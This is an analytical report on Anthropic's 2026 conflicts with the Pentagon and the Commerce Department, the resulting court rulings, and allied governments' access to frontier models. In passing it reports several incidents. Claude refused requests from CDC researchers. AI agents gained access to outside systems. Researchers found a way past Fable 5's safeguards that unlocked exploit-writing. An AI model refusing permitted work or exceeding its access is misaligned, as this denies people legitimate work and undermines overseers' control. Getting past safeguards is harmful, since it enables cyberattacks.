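US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputed. Pentagon users had looser terms than commercial customers, which allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But those terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that fire without human involvement.

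Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits, so it had to rely on the Pentagon to keep its word. It couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, and it couldn't alter a model or switch it off once it was running on the Pentagon's systems.

In autumn 2025, during talks about a new military service called GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* cites reports that the demand came after Anthropic asked how the military was using Claude, which made officials worry that the company might try to limit them. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "all lawful uses" clause.

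Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The objection to autonomous weapons is easier for a developer to defend because it concerns what the model can do, whereas the objection to surveillance is partly about what the law should say, a question on which a developer has no special standing.

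On 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats conflicted, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

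Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and he had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed formal determinations under two laws.

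The bargaining continued regardless. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said they were "very close".

The Treasury, the State Department and other civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days. An Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the risks of associating with it. The company estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

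### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's argument begins with who commands the armed forces. Todd Blanche, of the Justice Department, wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Put together from the memo, the court arguments and its supporters' statements, the case runs as follows:

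1. Elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide how the military operates, within the law.
2. A supplier that forbids some lawful uses takes part of that decision for itself.
3. The supplier trains each new version of the model, and nobody can fully inspect what the training has done.
4. The military can't stay with an old version, because AI changes so quickly.
5. If the military doesn't trust the supplier, it can't safely rely on the model, and it should remove the model before soldiers' lives depend on it.

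The Pentagon offered some evidence for its distrust. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. In 2025, Claude had also refused requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

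Anthropic could answer much of this. Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to Claude's use in that operation. The CDC had been using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But if Michael's account of the December meeting is right, it is a serious point in the Pentagon's favour, because an officer who must phone a company in San Francisco during an operation doesn't fully control it.

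The concern about future versions is also hard to dismiss. In May, government lawyer Sharon Swingle told the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. Judge Gregory Katsas thought it hardly mattered whether the current model was safe to rely on, because the AI would be totally different in three months. But he also asked what was wrong with a limit on autonomous weapons if the model wasn't reliable enough to choose targets, according to Courthouse News Service. Swingle replied that the company's limits amounted to "an operational veto".

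This argument gives the Pentagon a good reason not to buy Claude, and Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said in May that it could have simply declined to. But Hegseth's announcement implied that a company that sells boots to the army could not use Claude for its accounts, and the argument doesn't explain why. The government's distrust also depended entirely on Anthropic's intentions, because it conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other opaque model. A supplier that states its limits openly has also given the Pentagon more warning than one that accepts every contract term and trains its model as it likes.

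Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the Pentagon on narrower grounds. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected that a supplier of critical technology had kept some control over lawful military uses after agreeing to provide the technology.

### Who supported Anthropic

Anthropic's competitors accepted the terms it had refused. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in that agreement "safety theater".

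Some employees of two of those competitors, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Four technology trade associations also filed a supporting brief, as did former military secretaries and retired officers, 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute.

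A developer or contractor could profit from Anthropic's exclusion and still worry about being excluded next. In the California case, associations of government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process, and AI employees warned that the measures would discourage open debate about the technology's dangers. People could accept these objections to how the government acted and still think the Pentagon was right about who should set limits on military AI.

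### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Lin, in California, suspended the measures challenged in her court, including the boycott by contractors. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion made under the other law. It weighed a limited financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing military technology during an active conflict. For months afterwards Anthropic could not take on new defence contracts but could keep its contracts with other agencies.

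Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. The law at issue, Section 3252 of Title 10, dates from 2010 and covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. She held that Congress had meant covert acts, not open insistence on contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its records contained no discussion of milder measures. The regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

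The government's factual case had weakened too. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from future updates, and the government no longer disputed that Anthropic had no access to models already in use. It also conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order that military contractors stop dealing with Anthropic.

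Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which violates the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand, which violates the Fifth. Michael had written in his memo that the risk grew when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate argument that the president had no power to issue his order, and she did not require the Pentagon to use Claude.

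Anthropic welcomed the decision, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, but the label still stood under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that exclusion 2–1. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how much depended on the wording of the two statutes.

| | 2010 law (Lin, California) | 2018 law (D.C. Circuit) |
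|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Which conduct counts | Sabotage, malicious additions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious additions, taking data or other manipulation |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon punish speech? | Yes | No |
| Could it act without prior notice? | No | Yes, because it needed to act quickly |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

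As Huamani reported in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". But Katsas, writing for the majority, reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" the product by training Claude not to perform certain tasks, whatever the motive.

The majority also asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was involved, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). That helps explain why the CDC's problem counted against Anthropic even though the company had since dealt with it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory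 send updates.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", so it covers only subversive or deceptive acts. Otherwise the government could exclude any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction officials disliked. The National Law Review shares some of this worry and suggests that, on the majority's reading, a software company could become a supply-chain risk because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

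The different wording explains why the courts disagreed about supply-chain risk but not why they disagreed about speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the reasoning of the majority, which concluded that the Pentagon acted because Amodei refused the contract term. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to 200 million dollars in July 2025. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026, and acted only when he refused the term.

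Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same events. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, but no one at the Pentagon called them a security risk until the dispute became public. The government punished the company the day after Amodei's statement.

Both courts may be partly right, because they judged different measures. Anthropic's refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own supply chain, the measure the D.C. Circuit reviewed. It doesn't explain the boycott by contractors, which had no legal basis and extended to non-military work. A wish to make an example of the company explains the boycott better.

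On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). The government opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

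Going into December 2026, the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but civilian agencies could still buy it. It was unclear how far the ban reached in practice. According to Steptoe, as of mid-October the Pentagon had not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly.

### The June export order

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted tighter limits on its model than the government did. In June it wanted looser ones.

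Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump's executive order. Soon afterwards, a US company told senior officials that researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The method reportedly gave access to the model's full ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* names the company as Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service.

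At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. It threatened criminal and civil penalties (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026) and mentioned the risk that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models (Kim, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, 2026). But Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

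Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably tell foreign users from Americans at such short notice. Its other models stayed available, so a customer that had built its service on Fable 5 could go back to an older Claude model, though it might have to redo some work.

Officials and Anthropic's defenders disagree about what happened before the letter. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model should stay locked down for perhaps a few weeks while the government strengthened its own security. Transformer concluded that the government wanted to stop everyone from using Fable and used export law because it was available.

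Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risk. He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said that this kind of letter doesn't require a formal review. Nobody has published the assessment, so outsiders can't judge whether the bypass was serious enough to justify a worldwide shutdown.

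The government's best argument was one Anthropic had made itself in April, when it withheld Mythos Preview to give defenders time. If giving defenders time is a good reason for a company to delay a release, it is also a good reason for a government to require the delay. Anthropic partly agreed, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was fair, clear and based on technical facts.

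The legal basis was new. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies and on a regulation about foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies three problems. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, is not an export. And the military intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, while the order applied to all foreigners. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

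Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government began easing the order before the case had resolved much. On 26 June it let certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic said the approved American organisations run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that neither model needed an export licence any longer, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). S&P Global calls the reversal partial, but Lutnick's letter covers both models.

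The order had lasted 18 days. It worked because Anthropic still controlled its models. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it from every customer in an evening, so its home government can force it to do so. The same order would have achieved very little against a developer that had already published its model's weights.

### Cooperation before an order

On 26 June, the day the government first relaxed its order against Anthropic, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had shown officials what the new models could do, and at their request it released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. According to Mayer Brown, the company called this a "short-term step" towards wider release in the following weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future models.

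The government got from OpenAI much of what officials said they had wanted from Anthropic two weeks earlier, without sending a letter. It is hard to say whether OpenAI's choice was voluntary. When a member of Congress asked what would make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. OpenAI had just watched the government use one of those tools on a rival. It may also have shared the government's concern, and a few weeks' delay was a minor sacrifice for good relations with the officials who might judge its next model.

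On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). The companies had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to newer standards, which the weaknesses do not affect.

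Here the companies' decision matched the government's interest almost completely, so neither side had to give way. The government needed time to replace vulnerable systems. The companies weren't selling the discoveries, so they lost little by keeping quiet, and publishing the methods would have helped criminals attack the companies' customers.

### Why some cases became conflicts

Early notice helps but isn't enough to prevent a conflict. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before giving it to anyone outside the company, and the White House still opposed its plan to widen access in April. In June, if the official's account is right, the government made its request before the release and Anthropic went ahead anyway.

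The administration's hostility towards Anthropic probably made things worse. Trump called the company "radical left", and Transformer wrote that it was hard to tell whether the June order was meant to protect safety or to hurt a company the government disliked. But hostility can't explain everything, since the same administration worked with Anthropic on Mythos in April and received the company's warning about cryptography in December.

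The concession the government asked for seems to matter more. OpenAI gave up a few weeks of general sales. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permanently abandon two limits that the company regarded as part of the reason it existed, so no compromise on timing could have settled the dispute. Fable 5 fits this explanation less well, because a short pause might have satisfied officials in that case too. Anthropic may have trusted its filters or not expected the government to act.

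This explanation is tentative because there are so few cases and they influenced one another. Without the order against Anthropic, for example, OpenAI might have released GPT-5.6 to everyone at once.

### What a company keeps when the state objects

The government could stop Anthropic from supplying a model much more easily than it could make the company supply one on new terms. A single letter was enough to take Fable 5 offline worldwide within hours. Yet Anthropic kept its two limits through three months of negotiation, an ultimatum and the threat of billions in lost revenue. In February the government punished the company and turned to other suppliers, but it did not override the refusal. It did not replace Anthropic's decision with its own until June.

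A company only has to switch something off to obey an order to stop, and officials can easily check that it has. But an order to supply would require its engineers to train and maintain models for a purpose they opposed, and the Pentagon's fear of hidden changes suggests it would have had little trust in the result. The Defense Production Act might still work on a company whose staff had no strong objection.

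Anthropic refused to consent to the uses its contract forbade, but its refusal may not have stopped the military from pursuing them with AI. The Pentagon already held copies of Claude that the company could neither monitor nor disable, so only the Pentagon's compliance with the contract prevented it from using Claude in those ways. Other developers had agreed to "all lawful uses."

Neither court thought Anthropic had a right to do business on its own terms. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers, and Katsas held that the Constitution didn't require the Pentagon to keep a contract it considered dangerous. Lin's ruling gives a narrower protection to a developer that refuses the government and says why: officials can't respond by cutting it off from customers over whom they have no statutory power. If her decision survives, it will matter most to companies that sell mainly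 to private customers, because a government can still badly damage one that depends on defence contracts.

Courts are also better at stopping a long punishment than a short one. Lin suspended the February measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, which was fast for a court. The export order lasted 18 days and kept the models from most customers for more than two weeks. A government that only wants to delay a release may never have to defend its reasons before a judge.

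The D.C. Circuit's decision could weaken developers' position further. If it stands, an agency will be allowed to exclude a supplier because its model refuses lawful tasks, however good the reason. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so before adding a new refusal, each would have to consider whether the Pentagon might one day object.

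## Foreign governments: dependence, access and refusal

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to obey the export order of June 2026, it also cut off users in countries whose governments had no part in the decision. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic* quotes the British MP Al Carns as saying that British researchers had been studying the model and hospitals had been trying it out. The British government couldn't vote against the order and had no contract it could enforce.

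### Dependence on a company and on its government

If a government that depends on a developer lost the model, it would have to go to the trouble of switching, and the next best option would be lower in quality.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that two recent open models from China, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well in cybersecurity as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. Nobody can withdraw an open model, so these figures give a rough upper limit on how far a government would fall behind if it were cut off from closed models and willing to use open ones. A lag of a few months would hardly matter to a ministry that summarises documents, but it might matter to a cybersecurity agency if attackers had the newer model.

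A government that moves its work from Claude to an OpenAI model depends less on Anthropic but just as much on the US government, because US export law covers both companies.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how states exploit this kind of position in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). International networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers connect to the hubs that others already use. A state with jurisdiction over a hub, and the legal power to give it orders, can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their main examples was SWIFT, the company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funds, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American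 and European pressure.

A government can restrict access to an AI model through the domestic company that hosts it, as the June order did with Anthropic's models. It could also monitor the model's users. Digital Magazin's *Cloud* explains that the US CLOUD Act can oblige American technology companies to disclose data to US authorities, and that a legal opinion written for Germany's interior ministry found this applies even to data stored in the European Union.

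The comparison with SWIFT is imperfect because SWIFT is valuable only when other banks use it, while a hospital can get good results from an AI model that nobody else uses. No bank can replace SWIFT by writing better software. AI is concentrated in a few companies mainly because training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of money, chips and skill, so a rich enough country could in principle train one alone. It might then depend on foreign chips instead of foreign models. According to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026), the EU makes less than 10% of the world's semiconductors and relies almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones.

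Dependence can make a government accept a decision that it thinks nobody had the right to make. Suppose officials in Brussels believe that a company in San Francisco has no right to choose which countries repair their systems first. They would gain nothing by denouncing the company and might get the model by negotiating, so they will probably negotiate, agree to its conditions and thank it in public. A government's courtesy is therefore poor evidence that it accepts Anthropic's authority.

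### Waiting for Mythos

Britain got access to Mythos Preview before any other foreign government. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), its AI Security Institute was the only non-American government body to receive the model for safety testing in April, and security experts widely cited the findings it published six days after the announcement. Britain could offer expert testing in return for access, because it is one of the few governments that employ people who can test a frontier model properly.

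The EU waited five months for access to Anthropic's Mythos. At a hearing in the European Parliament on 6 May, Lucilla Sioli, who directs the EU's AI Office, said that talks with Anthropic had not yet produced access. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Anthropic had declined an invitation to meet members of the parliament and representatives of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because it came at short notice. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier responded that once the AI Office could enforce the AI Act in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access."

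George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led OpenAI's talks with the European Commission, wrote in May to offer a new model that could find flaws in software. OpenAI later gave GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Newman (2026) in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

In late May, after weeks of fruitless contact, Commission officials flew to San Francisco to ask Anthropic's executives in person. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Give EU's Cybersecurity Agency Access To Mythos* reported that the company told the Commission a few days later that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. According to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure. They had not done so when the export order arrived, and Anthropic then told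 ENISA that access was no longer possible. Techzine notes that some other members of Glasswing, including the security company Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview, which the order didn't mention.

ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which neither ENISA nor the British institute received, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

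| Model | UK AI Security Institute | ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Yes, in April | Anthropic offered access in late May and withdrew the offer in June |
| Mythos 5 | Yes, before release, according to a British minister | Yes, by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 | Not at release | Not by 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes, before release | Yes, by 10 September |

The US government could also block foreign access to Anthropic's models. HWSW's *Az EU is hozzáférhet az Anthropic Mythoshoz* reported in June that the company had needed special permission from the US government to share Mythos with the EU, and that Washington generally opposed giving the model to foreigners. The White House had already objected in April to Anthropic's plan to widen access. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) reported that by July the administration was deciding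 which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. A foreign government that asked Anthropic for a model therefore depended partly on Washington's decision, and if the request was denied, it might not know which of them had refused. A developer can use that uncertainty to blame its government for a refusal it wanted anyway.

The AI Act probably did not get ENISA its access. Anthropic made its offer before the AI Office's powers took effect on 2 August, the United States lifted its export order between that offer and the Commission's announcement of the access, and Regnier himself credited "constructive engagement". The timing does fit Regnier's warning, since the announcement came less than six weeks after the powers took effect. But the Act is poorly suited to securing access. One of its heaviest sanctions is to remove a model from the European market, which is no threat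 to a company already withholding the model from Europe. The Commission could threaten to remove Anthropic's other models instead, but carrying out that threat would deprive European customers of them.

The Commission has found the Act more useful for requesting information. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had gained access to outside systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. Several campaign groups and members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market.

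Some Europeans doubted that access to Mythos mattered so much. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the May hearing that companies were already repairing their software with less sophisticated models. Despina Spanou of the Commission said that Europe shouldn't neglect existing basic security rules. Being refused access may have made Europeans more inclined to play down its importance, but the institute's figures on open models suggest the doubters had a point.

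China's position is harder to establish. The Next Web described it as an argument that the United States can't claim sovereignty over AI while private companies decide who may use its most important capability, but the outlet quoted no Chinese official. A week before the White House objected to wider access, it had accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, so waiting for access was never an option for Chinese developers. They have built their own models, and other countries can now use the open ones as a fallback.

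### Allies and the June cut-off

The order came days before G7 leaders met at Évian-les-Bains in France. The EU said the order showed why Europe needed "technological sovereignty", and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, saw it as proof of the risk of relying on a few powerful American companies, according to Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7*. Organisations in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, India, Australia and South Korea had been using Anthropic's restricted models to look for flaws in energy, water, health and telecommunications systems, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*.

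President Emmanuel Macron of France warned the other leaders that American AI companies would suffer if Washington could cut off access overnight. Farrell and Newman had similarly predicted that whenever a state uses a hub as a weapon, it gives everyone else a reason to build around it. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) pointed out that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI are based on expected worldwide adoption of their best models, and quoted a Deutsche Bank strategist who thought a lasting restriction would hurt American technology firms.

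India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said democracies needed unrestricted access to advanced models to protect their critical infrastructure. Amodei asked the leaders not to let AI divide them, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined him in calling for cooperation led by the United States. Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral said the main question for other countries was whether they controlled their own supply of AI. Aidan Gomez of the Canadian developer Cohere said dependence on a few American groups harmed allies' sovereignty. Each of these executives recommended the policy that would bring their company more customers, though all of them may have been sincere.

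Several delegations talked to Lutnick about a "trusted partner" status, which would have exempted approved countries and companies. The summit ended without an agreement, and Washington also rejected a request for a bilateral exemption. Trusted partner status would have made access more predictable, although Washington would still have chosen the partners.

Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight", as The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) reported. Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader, wrote in one post that he wanted Fable 5 back and that the Netherlands should hurry to develop its own models. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, blamed Britain for having expensive energy and for putting safety before opportunity.

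Many of these people were out of office or campaigning for it, so they risked little by speaking strongly. Still, they were mostly angry at the US government and said little against Anthropic. A developer that obeys an order from its own government may keep its foreign customers' goodwill but still lose some of their business, because they have learned that it can't promise to keep supplying them.

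### Promises, money and working systems

The European Commission proposed its main plan for reducing dependence, a tech sovereignty package, on 3 June, nine days before the cut-off, so it can't have been a response to it. Europe imports more than 80% of its digital services, infrastructure and intellectual property, mostly from the United States, according to Blancato's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026). The Commission's package contained two proposed laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act and a second Chips Act, along with strategies for open-source software and for AI in the energy industry. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that Europe could not risk depending on others for the technology that runs its hospitals and power grids (European Commission, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026).

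Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) explains that the large sums in the package are mostly targets for money the Commission hopes to attract, much of it private, rather than budgets. The sums are 120 billion euros more for semiconductors, 200 billion for data centres by 2036, 100 billion for cloud services, AI and very large computing centres called gigafactories, and 2 billion over seven years for open-source software. Much less had happened by the end of the year than these figures imply.

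| Step | Date | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's own cloud contracts | April | Awarded to four groups of mostly European suppliers |
| Cloud and AI Development Act, Chips Act 2.0 | 3 June | Drafts under negotiation |
| British funding for domestic AI | Minister's statement, 16 June | A commitment of 1.6 billion pounds |
| Call for AI gigafactories | 30 July | Bidding still open in November, with a target of 20 billion euros |

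Only the cloud contracts clearly moved work to European suppliers, and they predate both the package and the cut-off. A minister told the House of Lords that Britain has committed 500 million pounds to AI companies and 1.1 billion to hardware (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

The News International also listed French and German intelligence agencies that now work with European companies, and reported that Germany's armed forces had rejected contracts with Palantir, an American data-analysis company. It presented these decisions as effects of the ban, but they probably began earlier for other reasons, because the article appeared only a week after the order and intelligence agencies don't choose suppliers that fast. A contract for data-analysis software also doesn't show that an agency has replaced a frontier model.

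The draft cloud law would only partly address the fear that a foreign government could shut down cloud services. According to Digital Magazin, the law sets four levels of sovereignty for cloud services that public bodies use. The first requires only that data stay in European data centres, and the Commission expects it to cover 70% of government data. A ban on remote shutdown by a non-EU state starts at the second level, so about 30% of government data would have that protection if the Commission's estimates are right.

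Irion and Warso conclude in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) that the law is more likely to preserve the present market than to help European suppliers grow. The three largest American cloud companies hold about 70% of that market, and European companies hold 13%. Some companies, mostly from outside the EU, object instead that the proposal is discriminatory, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). The two members leading the Parliament's work on the law want common standards and accredited auditors, so that suppliers can't shop around for an easy certificate. One of them, Reinier van Lanschot, warned that Europe's critical systems "run on someone else's technology, and someone else can switch it off" (Matheson, *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act*, 2026).

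A European cloud also doesn't give Europe its own frontier model. Mistral is the closest the EU has to a domestic supplier of frontier models, and in June it was seeking investment at a valuation of about $23 billion, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's. In September von der Leyen told the European Parliament that Europe didn't have to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it. She wanted European computing capacity and models tailored to European industry.

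That approach could still reduce the danger of a cut-off if European institutions ran open models on their own machines for essential work and bought American models for everything else. The models doing the essential work would be several months behind, but no foreign official could turn them off. If hospitals relied on hosted American models, European data centres would protect their records, but the hospitals could still lose access to the models.

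### Britain's voluntary access

Britain had coped with its dependence differently, by making itself useful to American developers. This seemed to work until 24 September 2026, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

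Some coverage made this sound like the companies' own decision. Kelly's (2026) headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, names only the two developers, although the article explains the White House's role. Enikos' *ΗΠΑ* says they had to choose between turning away one of the world's best-resourced government testers and annoying the Trump administration. The White House had made a request, not an order, but Anthropic knew from June what could follow if it refused.

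The institute kept some access. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. The one model it was confirmed to lack access to was Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to a set of American organisations while the company worked with the US government on wider access.

The American official who defended the policy said that the government wanted to secure US systems before sharing new models with partners. The British government replied that the risks "do not stop at national borders". There is a reasonable argument for the American position. If a model can break into American networks, each additional copy or account gives a hostile state something else to steal, and an ally's systems may be easier to enter. The argument is much weaker once the developer is selling the model to the public, because foreign testers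 can then use it anyway. Withholding a model from partners also means losing whatever a second team of testers might find.

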